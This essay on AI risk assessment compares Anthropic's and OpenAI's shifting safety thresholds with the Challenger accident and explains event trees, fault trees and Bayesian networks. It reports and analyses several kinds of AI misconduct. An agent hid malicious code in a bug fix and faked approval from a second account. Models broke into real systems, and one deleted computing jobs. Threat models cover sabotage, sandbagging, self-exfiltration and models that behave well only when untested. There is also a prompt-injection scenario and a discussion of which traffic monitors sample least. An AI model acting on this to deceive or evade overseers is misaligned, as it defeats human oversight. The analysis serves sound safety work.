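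In February 2026 the doubt was about a different threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had this ability, and said the assessments it had to use were more subjective than it would like. This time it declared that the model had not crossed the threshold. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which is roughly what crossing the threshold would have required. The practical difference was therefore small, but Anthropic had stated a conclusion that the evidence could not support with much confidence.

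For the code agent, the company could adopt a rule that it will treat the agent as above the line unless tests have shown by 1 March that the agent stays below it. Only the head of security could lift that presumption, and only based on a named test.

### How launch criteria slipped before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, and wrote up his own findings in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report.

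Feynman found that the criteria in NASA's flight readiness reviews had gradually become less strict. Engineers had seen O-ring erosion and gas leaks on earlier flights, but because those flights returned safely, officials accepted the same problems on the next one. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot gives little assurance about the second.

Officials also claimed a safety factor of three, because on one flight the gas had eroded the ring a third of the way through its radius, and tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge. If engineers design a beam not to crack, and a truck then cracks it a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it has not fallen down. The designers had never meant the rings to erode, so any erosion showed that something was wrong and that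 nobody understood it.

Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle had also diverged, with working engineers putting it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and management at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that management's figure would allow a launch every day for 300 years with one expected loss. The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 flights with solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought special care might bring that to just below 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before the shuttle was retired in 2011.

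The 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident were very weak evidence for management's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 risk per flight, because they were nearly as likely under a much higher risk. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. Similarly, a developer that has released several models with a known weakness and seen no disaster has only very weak evidence that the risk is low.

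### Anthropic's thresholds before version 3.0, in 3.0 and in 3.4

Anthropic's policy is the best-documented case of changing risk criteria in AI, because the company published nine versions of it, with a changelog, between September 2023 and July 2026. Until 2026, the company had a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's treatment of autonomy shows how a developer can gradually drop a threshold. In 2023, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that only prompted further tests, because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not require the stronger safeguards. By version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had dropped the tests too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains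 that Anthropic now simply assumes its models have full autonomy. Each step has a defence, but the policy no longer requires Anthropic to measure an ability that would once have triggered stronger safeguards.

In May 2025, the month it first had to meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic also narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft of the model by sophisticated insiders. Its published reason was that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, not from stolen weights. Karnofsky recalls that some staff had thought the company was aiming to stop even technical employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. The published reason may be right, but outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because its analysis had improved or because it had a deadline to meet.

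The largest changes came in 2026, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) in February and four further revisions, ending with version 3.4 in July:

| | Before 3.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Two thresholds: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up AI progress | One threshold: a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |
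| New biological or chemical weapons | Substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes | Significant help towards weapons far worse than COVID-19 | A stand-in for scarce world-leading experts, for weapons comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| If safeguards fall short | No training or deployment | Delay only in certain competitive situations | The same, with a note that Anthropic may pause in other cases |

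Anthropic removed the entry-level research threshold on 24 February 2026, two weeks after calling it increasingly difficult to rule out. Version 3.0 added a threshold for sabotage by AI systems, which covers much of the danger the old one was meant to flag. But it left a long gap below the remaining research threshold, and Anthropic conceded that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

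The wording of that remaining threshold then changed twice. Version 3.0 could mean either that AI doubled researchers' productivity or that it doubled overall progress, and in April Anthropic chose the second, more demanding meaning. By July, progress had to be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen without much help from AI. If a normal year's progress in capability is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute, the threshold would require a year's progress equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

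Suppose a chip shortage halves the pace that human researchers could manage alone, and AI tools double it back to normal. Under version 3.4, this would not count as dramatic acceleration, although half the progress now depends on AI. Anthropic argues that such a trend would probably continue without speeding up, and it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That purpose is clear, but a company could come to rely on AI for its research without crossing this part of the threshold.

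Version 3.3, in May 2026, changed the weapons threshold in two opposing ways. It lowered the required harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, which makes the threshold easier to reach. It also raised the required ability from giving significant help to standing in for one of a few hundred top specialists, which makes the threshold harder to reach. Readers can't tell from the text whether the new threshold is stricter overall, because that depends on the model being tested.

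Tests have become less strict, as has the wording. Mowshowitz complains that Claude models now pass Anthropic's tests for automated research, and that the company then relies on impressions, including a survey of its own staff. A developer can instead replace a test that has become too easy with a harder one, as OpenAI did when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently.

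### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment, and what critics answered

In version 3.0 Anthropic separated what the whole industry should do from what it would do alone. It now promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold if it has clear evidence that it leads the field, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Mowshowitz points out that these conditions omit the most likely situation, a close race against a competitor with weaker safeguards. He presumes that Anthropic would go ahead in that case.

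Karnofsky gives several reasons for the change. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models against state-backed attackers once they reached its higher thresholds. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of this happening within two years, and he saw no way to be ready except by pausing, perhaps for years. He thinks a pause by one company would achieve little, because some competitors would treat it as an opportunity and the public would see it as a false alarm if nobody could show that the danger was high.

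His most revealing reason is that he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic, under its own policy, to stop or slow down at great cost. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure, and he expects more honest reports now that a bad finding no longer triggers a halt.

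An insider's account of this pressure deserves weight because it runs against his employer's interest, but it supports more than one remedy. Anthropic weakened the consequence so that its staff could measure honestly, when it could instead have kept the consequence and given the measuring to people with no stake in the result. Mowshowitz cites a commenter who concludes, more harshly, that if a company can't trust itself to measure the abilities that would make it pause, its experiment in self-governance has failed, though gracefully, since the company noticed.

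Mowshowitz mainly objects that version 3.0 requires nothing to happen before a release. Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that their systems are safe, and then judges the strength of its own argument. He doubts that many companies would find their own arguments weak. Anthropic partly agrees. It acknowledges that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally decide. Until they do, the criterion isn't fixed, and a company can meet it without changing anything.

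Karnofsky replies that rigid commitments can bind a company to the wrong actions, and that staff will then follow the letter of the commitments and ignore their purpose. He also says the old policy set a demanding but achievable goal, which led Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons than it otherwise would have. That success is evidence for keeping criteria fixed as well as for making them achievable.

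### OpenAI's framework since April 2025

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, ruled out releasing any model with more than "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 edition could allow OpenAI to release even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Tying release to competitors' actions was a real change, but the two rules are not directly comparable, because the first edition rated risk after safeguards and the second rates capability before them.

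OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it confirms that another developer has released a comparable system without comparable protection, finds that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces it, and stays more protective than that developer. These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards secretly. But they make its minimum level of protection depend on the least careful developer, and nobody has defined "meaningfully". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, found it similarly unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide.

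The 2025 edition's written rule for Critical models was strict, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update was finished. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI applied the 2025 text and, in a single post, declared Astra Critical and judged its new safeguards sufficient for release.

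OpenAI had done substantial work by then, and had delayed Astra to do it. Yet outsiders saw the standard only together with the verdict that Astra met it. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, against 59% for its predecessor. The framework calls for a pass mark for each safeguard, but the post gives none, so a reader cannot tell whether 91.5% was a comfortable pass or a narrow one. (Other safeguards stand behind the refusals, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would succeed.)

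OpenAI has since adopted practices that are not in the 2025 edition. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and reports that a framework to codify this is still in progress. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release, and OpenAI was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. These steps go further than the 2025 edition because they apply at every stage, not only above a threshold, but they are looser about when work can resume. The 2025 edition called for a halt until a written standard existed, whereas OpenAI now decides case by case when to end a pause.

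### How a marginal criterion lets the total rise

A criterion based on marginal risk can fail even if everyone applies it honestly. Suppose a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 10% to the risk that already exists. Each release then becomes part of the existing risk for the next one. After ten releases the total is

1.1 × 1.1 × … × 1.1 (ten times) = 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the starting level.

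If the starting risk was 1 in 1,000 a year, it is now 2.6 in 1,000, although no single release broke the rule. After 25 releases, the risk is more than ten times its starting level. At one release every two months, that takes a little over four years. Five developers who each justify their releases by comparison with the other four's will reach that level sooner.

Fixing the baseline slows this down. If each release may add 10% of the original risk, ten releases double it. Capping the total is safer still. If all releases together may add only 10%, then once they reach that limit, the next one needs better safeguards or has to wait. Developers already fix the baseline in some of their thresholds. OpenAI compares a model's help with weapons to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares it to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Neither company has applied a fixed baseline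 to its rules on competitors.

Anthropic puts a check on arguments based on marginal risk. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when it thinks its models pose significant absolute risk, but this doesn't limit how large that risk can be.

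### Choosing the criterion after seeing the results

Suppose a safe system passes a test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. A safe system is then 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely to pass. Someone who began with even odds that a system was safe should, after it passes, put the odds at 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%.

If the assessor instead has five such tests, independent of each other, and can report whichever one the system passes, a safe system will almost always have a pass to report. An unsafe system fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so it passes at least one 67% of the time. A reported pass now favours safety by only 1 / 0.67, or about 1.5 to 1, and someone who began at even odds should be only 60% confident that the system is safe. Each test is as good as before, but a pass is much weaker evidence because the assessor can choose which test to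 report.

| Rule | Safe system passes | Unsafe system passes | A pass favours safety by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, named in advance | 90% | 20% | 4.5 to 1 |
| Any one of five, picked afterwards | 99.999% | 67% | 1.5 to 1 |
| At least four of five, fixed in advance | 92% | 0.7% | 137 to 1 |
| All five, fixed in advance | 59% | 0.03% | 1,845 to 1 |

Extra tests are therefore very valuable under a rule fixed in advance. Requiring a system to pass four of the five tests gives a safe system a slightly better chance of approval than the single test did, and lets through almost no unsafe ones. Real tests overlap, so the harm from picking among them and the benefit of adding them are both smaller than in this example. Both would be zero if the five tests always agreed.

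An assessor who can still choose between three wordings of a threshold, or between absolute and marginal risk, after testing has the same freedom as one who can choose between tests. Readers of the final report will see only the criterion that the system met.

### Telling a sound revision from a convenient one

Some criteria should change. Anthropic's phrase about compressing two years of progress into one had two meanings, and leaving it unchanged would have let the company choose between them later. Its rule of testing every three months led teams to test frequently but less thoroughly. Karnofsky asks people to judge each change on its merits rather than presume it is bad. That is reasonable, but outsiders often lack the information to do this and need signs they can check.

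Timing is the most useful sign of whether a revision was a response to a test result, because a revision made before anyone knows the result can't be. OpenAI's Critical standard does badly by this test because it appeared with the verdict. Anthropic's version 3.0 is harder to judge. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, and no model had officially crossed the threshold it removed, but the company already knew that its latest model was close. A developer can avoid the problem by applying a new criterion only to models it has not yet begun to test.

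Publishing the reasons for a change lets others check them. Anthropic does this well, marking and explaining the changes between most versions of its policy. In the 2024 update that extended the interval between tests from three months to six, it also disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. Readers who disagree with the extension can still see the reasons for it.

Developers who change a criterion rarely keep reporting the old one next to the new one for a while, although doing so takes little effort. Anthropic could state in each risk report whether its models would now cross the entry-level research threshold that it dropped. If the new criterion is better, readers will be able to see why from the comparison. If the models pass the new criterion but fail the old one, readers will know that the change in wording decided the outcome.

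Finally, someone who does not gain from the release should approve any change a company makes to its own criteria. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. That is better than letting the project team decide, but all of these people belong to the company's own structure. For the code agent, the company could give its insurer the written criteria before testing starts and agree that any later change needs the insurer's signature. The insurer would have to pay for a breach, so it would have no reason to accept a weaker test.

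## Tracing the pathways from system to harm

Once the company has written down its criteria, it can ask how its code agent might breach them. Suppose testers find that the agent can write a backdoor that looks like ordinary code. This finding alone isn't enough to estimate how likely the company is to lose its customer records. Something has to lead the agent to write a backdoor, the backdoor has to get past the company's checks, and an outsider has to find and use it before an engineer removes it. A risk pathway is a sequence of steps like these that leads from a system's capability or behaviour to a specific harm. The assessor writes out the pathways and estimates how likely each step is, given that the earlier steps have happened.

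### Writing a scenario that someone can estimate

The scenario "an attacker misuses the agent" is too vague for its risk to be estimated. A usable scenario should specify who acts, what access they have, what the agent does, which safeguards apply, and what the loss would be. For example, a criminal group hides instructions in a public software library. The agent reads them while updating a company's billing code and follows them by adding a secret login. The change passes review and goes live, and three weeks later the group copies two million customer records. The assessor can now ask narrower questions, such as how often the agent reads text from outside the company and how often it obeys instructions it finds there.

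Carpenter and colleagues want scenarios to include many causes and many measures that might have prevented the harm. They expect this to temper exaggerated fears as well as complacency, since a disaster that needs nine unlikely things to happen looks less likely once someone has written down all nine. But detail can also mislead, because a vivid story feels more probable even though every added detail makes that exact story less probable. The company needs the probability that planted text leads to any breach, whether it takes three weeks or three months.

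Computer security already has some of the vocabulary for tracing these pathways. Jackson and colleagues point to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the steps that real attackers take, and to FAIR, a method that splits cyber risk into how often attackers try, how vulnerable the target is, and how much a successful attack costs. Their designers had human attackers in mind, whose methods change fairly slowly. Neither shows how a particular ability of an AI system makes a particular attack possible.

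### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from a first event, here an agent putting a backdoor into a code change, and works forwards. The company has three safeguards: an AI reviewer reads the change, a human engineer reads it, and a monitor watches the live service for strange logins. Suppose each one misses 10% of the backdoors that reach it. Of 1,000 backdoors, the AI reviewer stops 900, the engineer stops 90 of the remaining 100, and the monitor stops 9 of the last 10, so one gets through. The tree has four endings, and the assessor gives each its own severity, because a backdoor that only the monitor stops has already been live for a while.

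A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards. The assessor writes "an outsider copies the customer records" at the top and asks what could directly cause it. Possible causes include the agent's backdoor, a stolen password and a bribed employee. Any one is enough, so they meet at an OR gate, where small probabilities roughly add. Below the backdoor is an AND gate, because the backdoor must exist and all three safeguards must fail. If those failures are independent, their probabilities multiply.

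Engineers then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the harm. The cut set for the backdoor contains four failures. If a stolen password can cause the harm by itself, the company should improve its password security before it pays for a better reviewer.

Both kinds of tree need a list of possible failures, a clear distinction between working and failing, and a rate for each failure. The list is hard to complete for an agent with so many possible uses. A tree also represents safeguards as barriers that either work or fail, whereas an agent can try to weaken or get around them.

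In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking test 122 times on models with internet access and their usual safeguards removed. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, describes the most serious case. An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a real bug fix, then used a second account to fake approval of the change. An event tree that gave a 10% chance of the reviewer missing the code would have been wrong about this attack, because the agent controlled the account that approved the change.

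### When one cause defeats every safeguard

The estimate of one backdoor in 1,000 depends on independence:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that 2% of the time a single cause defeats all three safeguards. An engineer may have switched them off with one setting, or the agent may have administrator rights over all of them. The rest of the time they fail independently, as before:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021, or about 21 in 1,000.

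The risk is 21 times as high, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it. Testing the safeguards one at a time would probably not reveal the problem. Each would fail 11.8% of the time instead of 10%, a difference that a few hundred trials could easily miss. Spending money on the individual safeguards hardly helps either:

| Change | Backdoors let through per 1,000, if failures are independent | With the shared cause |
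|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 21 |
| Each safeguard fails 5% of the time | 0.1 | 20.1 |
| Add a fourth safeguard that the same cause defeats | 0.1 | 20.1 |
| Halve the shared cause to 1% | 1 | 11 |

This can change the company's decision. Suppose there is a 1 in 40 chance that the agent writes a dangerous backdoor this year, and a 1 in 5 chance that a criminal uses it to cause a billion-dollar breach if it gets past the safeguards. If the safeguards fail independently, the yearly chance of that breach is 0.025 × 0.2 × 0.001, or 1 in 200,000, far below the company's limit of 1 in 10,000. With the shared cause, the chance is 1.05 in 10,000, just over the limit.

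Anthropic found a shared cause of this kind in its own systems. From May 2025 to April 2026, outside contractors who gave feedback on its models used them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached the staff who review such flags. The Next Web reported the scale in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 outside authorised testing, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse among them. That is reassuring about the outcome, but an assessor who had treated the filters and the review as independent safeguards, and multiplied their failure rates, would have greatly underestimated the chance that both would fail during those eleven months.

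### Bayesian networks

Safeguards can also fail together because the same backdoors are hard for all of them to detect. A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram in which arrows run between variables, usually from causes to effects, and a table gives each variable's probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values.

For the code agent, the assessor could draw one variable for whether the backdoor is subtle, with arrows to the three safeguards. Suppose one backdoor in five is subtle, and each safeguard misses 40% of the subtle ones and 2.5% of the crude ones. Each still misses 10% overall, since 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1. But the chance that all three miss is

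0.2 × 0.4³ + 0.8 × 0.025³ ≈ 0.013, or about 13 in 1,000.

This is 13 times the independent estimate, even though nobody has switched anything off. The assessor can also update the network as evidence comes in, including test results and incident reports. For example, if the AI reviewer has missed a backdoor, the chance that the backdoor is subtle rises from 20% to 80%, and the chance that the engineer will miss it too rises from 10% to 32.5%.

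A network whose arrows correctly show cause and effect can also distinguish observing something from changing it. For example, engineers may spend longer reviewing suspicious code, so code that received a long review may contain more backdoors than code that received a short one. Requiring longer reviews would not add backdoors, although someone looking only at the correlation might think so.

A Bayesian network requires many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten such causes needs 1,024. For AI, most would have to come from expert judgement, and Jackson and colleagues warn that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. Deciding which arrows to draw also takes judgement. If one setting turns off all three safeguards and nobody thinks to include it, the network treats their failures as independent. Standard networks also have no loops,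 so modelling an agent that learns from a failed attempt and tries another route requires a fresh copy of the network for each round.

### Three proposals for assessing AI

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) from reactors to AI in a framework called PRA for AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through a fixed taxonomy of a system's "aspects" so that they also consider dangers that aren't already widely discussed. The aspects fall into four groups. For the code agent, they might include its skill at writing software (capabilities), its knowledge of billing systems (domain knowledge), its permission to change the live service (affordances), and customers' privacy (impact domains).

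The assessors ask how each aspect could be a bottleneck and how several together could create a hazard. They trace pathways forwards from the system to the harm, as in an event tree, and backwards from the harm to the system, as in a fault tree. They record the results in a report card of risk bands, along with the assumptions and uncertainties. Bands suit weak evidence better than exact figures do, but assessors can use a band to tell whether the agent meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 only if the band has numerical edges and the limit falls outside them.

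SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, aims to estimate risk in numbers. Its assessors start with a scenario, split it into measurable parts, and first estimate the harm without AI. For a cyberattack, the parts are how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how often they succeed, and how much damage each success causes. The assessors then choose tests that indicate how much an AI model would help, and ask experts to translate a test score into a change in each part. Finally, a computer picks a value for every uncertain part and calculates the damage, repeating this thousands of times to produce a range of possible losses.

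This method suits a company that wants to know its marginal risk, because the starting estimate excludes AI. Its weakest step is using test scores to estimate real-world harm. A model that solves twice as many hacking puzzles may help a criminal twice as much, or hardly at all if the criminal's main obstacle is laundering the money.

The main alternative in the paper by Jackson and colleagues uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds. In a simple version, the assessor fixes the tolerable risk and works back to the ability that would exceed it. With the figures above, the company can tolerate a breach chance of 1 in 10,000, and a backdoor that gets through has a combined 1 in 200 chance of being written and exploited (1 in 40 times 1 in 5). The safeguards may therefore miss at most

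0.0001 / 0.005 = 0.02, or 1 backdoor in 50.

The company's earlier threshold of 1 in 100 would leave a safety factor of two. But if the agent is ten times as likely to write a backdoor as the engineers assumed, the threshold should have been 1 in 500.

SaferAI's approach suits a decision about one model better, and the company can repeat it when the safeguards change. A threshold is easier to apply, because testers only have to check whether a model exceeds it, but it goes out of date without anyone noticing, such as when criminals get better at exploiting backdoors. The two approaches can use the same network in opposite directions, so a bad estimate of any step causes errors in both.

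Jackson and colleagues regard Wisakanto's framework as a base that either approach can build on. This is plausible because both approaches first need a good list of pathways. But Wisakanto and several SaferAI researchers co-wrote the paper with Jackson, so this is not an independent judgment. There is also no record of AI catastrophes against which to check any of the three approaches.

### How Anthropic argues that misalignment risk is low

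Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the most detailed pathway argument that an AI developer has published. A risk report is a developer's periodic statement of the risks from its systems. One part covers "misalignment in high-stakes settings", in which an AI model inside a powerful organisation uses its access to tamper with the organisation's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The analysis focuses on Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger internal model called Model 2.

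Anthropic calls a model's processing misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this definition excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic's previous *Risk Report* (February 2026) had listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as one way the danger could arise. The narrower definition simplifies the argument, but it leaves out cases like one that Anthropic disclosed, in which an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs, apparently by accident.

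Anthropic considers eight pathways:

1. The model holds back effort across safety research in general.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It plants backdoors in code to help future misaligned models.
4. It poisons the training data of future models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and operates on its own.
6. It keeps running inside the company without permission.
7. It undermines research at other AI developers.
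8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

It then divides the risk from these pathways by the kind of misalignment behind it. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, appearing across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only under conditions narrow enough for testers to have missed. For each kind,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards do not prevent.

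The total is the sum of the three. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, and he is right that it has to be true whatever the risk is. The work is in the claims that Anthropic uses to fill it in:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Prevention of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
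| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Likely (Claim 5) |

The gap in the middle row makes the argument rely heavily on Claim 3. Pervasive misalignment in a widely used model could do enormous harm, and Anthropic thinks prevention is only "somewhat likely", so the low total risk depends mainly on the probability being very low. Without numbers, readers cannot tell whether "very low" is low enough to offset an unlimited harm.

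Context-dependent misalignment may also be worse than its place in the scheme suggests. Mowshowitz notes that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model would behave well in every evaluation and badly only when its actions had real consequences.

### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Claim 1 is not in the table, but it supports much of the table's content. The claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the checks Anthropic relies on. Anthropic cites tests in which the models were poor at complicated reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at choosing when to misbehave.

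Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3. It saw no severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models. When it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were conspicuous. It doubts that its ordinary training produced severe pervasive misalignment, and its assessment of the new models found none. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on each of two arguments, only "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

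Adding up evidence in this way is reasonable if the arguments fail independently. Suppose each of four checks would miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If their failures were independent, all four would miss it 0.2⁴ of the time, or about 1 in 600. But if 5% of misaligned models had covert capabilities strong enough to defeat all four checks, the checks would miss about 1 in 20, which is 32 times as many. Such capabilities are a shared cause of failure, like the setting that turned off three safeguards at once.

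In support of Claim 5, Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe through most of the pathways, that some attempts would happen where monitors look, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then step in. This argument is an event tree, and its result depends heavily on how much traffic the monitors check. Anthropic checks a 25% sample of potentially consequential actions by its common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic from models that use tools. If a monitor recognised every harmful act in its sample, the chance of detecting at least one of ten attempts would be 94% at the first rate and 2% at the second. The real chances are higher because other monitors cover some of the same traffic. A model that could tell which traffic Anthropic samples least would make all of its attempts there.

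Mowshowitz's sharpest objection is to Claim 6. If pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic does not know about it, then its monitoring has already failed, and nobody should expect that monitoring to prevent the harm. The formula's second and third kinds of misalignment are unknown by definition, so any estimate of the share of harm that gets through must assume that Anthropic has missed them. Anthropic's weaker wording for Claim 6 allows for some of this, but Mowshowitz thinks not enough.

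Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. The first limitation it lists for its argument is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. It rates the overall risk as low, while Mowshowitz leans towards medium. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses the argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the review as questioning the methodology but agreeing that the risk is low.

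### Pathways that nobody listed

Even a perfect analysis of eight pathways would not limit the risk from a ninth. Anthropic addresses this in Claim 7, where it argues that its threat modelling is sufficient. It says that it searched carefully, that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of, and that for each one it has reason to expect that the harm is unlikely or that it would catch the problem in time.

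Mowshowitz finds the list useful but rejects this use of it. Anthropic has spent years preparing for these eight dangers, so its success against them is poor evidence that it could handle a danger it has not prepared for. The list would be better evidence if someone else had written it and Anthropic had seen it only after building its safeguards.

Anthropic can give a stronger reply, because some of its evidence does not depend on the list of pathways. If its models have no harmful aims and cannot hide what they do, the risk from pathways nobody has imagined is lower too. According to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), however, the evidence about Opus 4 gave strong reassurance against harms that would take long, reliable and hidden work, but less against harms that a single action could cause. A pathway missing from the list is therefore more worrying if it leads to harm through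 a single action.

The list has also changed since the pilot report, which had nine pathways. The February 2026 report had eight and a heading for "other pathways", and the August report replaced that heading with Claim 7. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how misalignment could spread between AI systems while they are in use, a danger that most developers had left out of their reports. For example, one agent could leave notes in a shared memory that change how later agents behave. Such spread could make several of the eight pathways more likely at once, so analysing them one by one would understate the danger.

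Real incidents have also followed unlisted pathways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The fourth case dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report.

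None of the eight pathways describes a model that attacks a stranger because it thinks the stranger is part of an exercise. Anthropic can fairly answer that these break-ins were not catastrophes and so fall outside Claim 7. The break-ins still show that a serious event can happen in a way the assessors were not watching for, and go unnoticed for months.

Carpenter and colleagues sort possible disasters into those nobody has imagined, those someone has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that have happened. Writing scenarios moves events from the first group into the second, where people can estimate them, but it does not show how many remain in the first.

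A method ecologists use to count fish in a lake can roughly estimate how many pathways have been missed. Suppose the company's engineers list 20 pathways for the code agent, its insurer independently lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The insurer found half of the engineers' pathways, so it probably found about half of all pathways, which suggests a total of 15 / 0.5 = 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes every pathway is equally easy to think of, and some will be hard for everyone.

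The company can then reserve part of its risk limit for the missing pathways. If its limit is 1 in 10,000 and it requires the combined risk from the listed pathways to stay below 1 in 20,000, half the limit remains for the rest. The choice of half is a judgement, and the company should reserve more if it keeps logging incidents that were on neither list.

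## What evaluations can and cannot show

The company can test its code agent to get numbers for the steps of a pathway. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do under set conditions. Suppose testers ask the agent 100 times to hide a backdoor in a code change, and the company's reviewers miss 4 of the backdoors. This shows that the agent can get a backdoor past these reviewers. If the reviewers had caught all 100, the testers would have learned only that the agent fails with these instructions, these tools and this amount of effort. A criminal who spent three months working with the agent might still get a backdoor past them.

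### Why a success shows more than a failure

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that safety tests can set a lower bound on a system's abilities but not an upper bound. A system that succeeds at a task can do at least that much, but testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything it can do. A system that fails a task now could succeed later with more training, better tools or different prompting.

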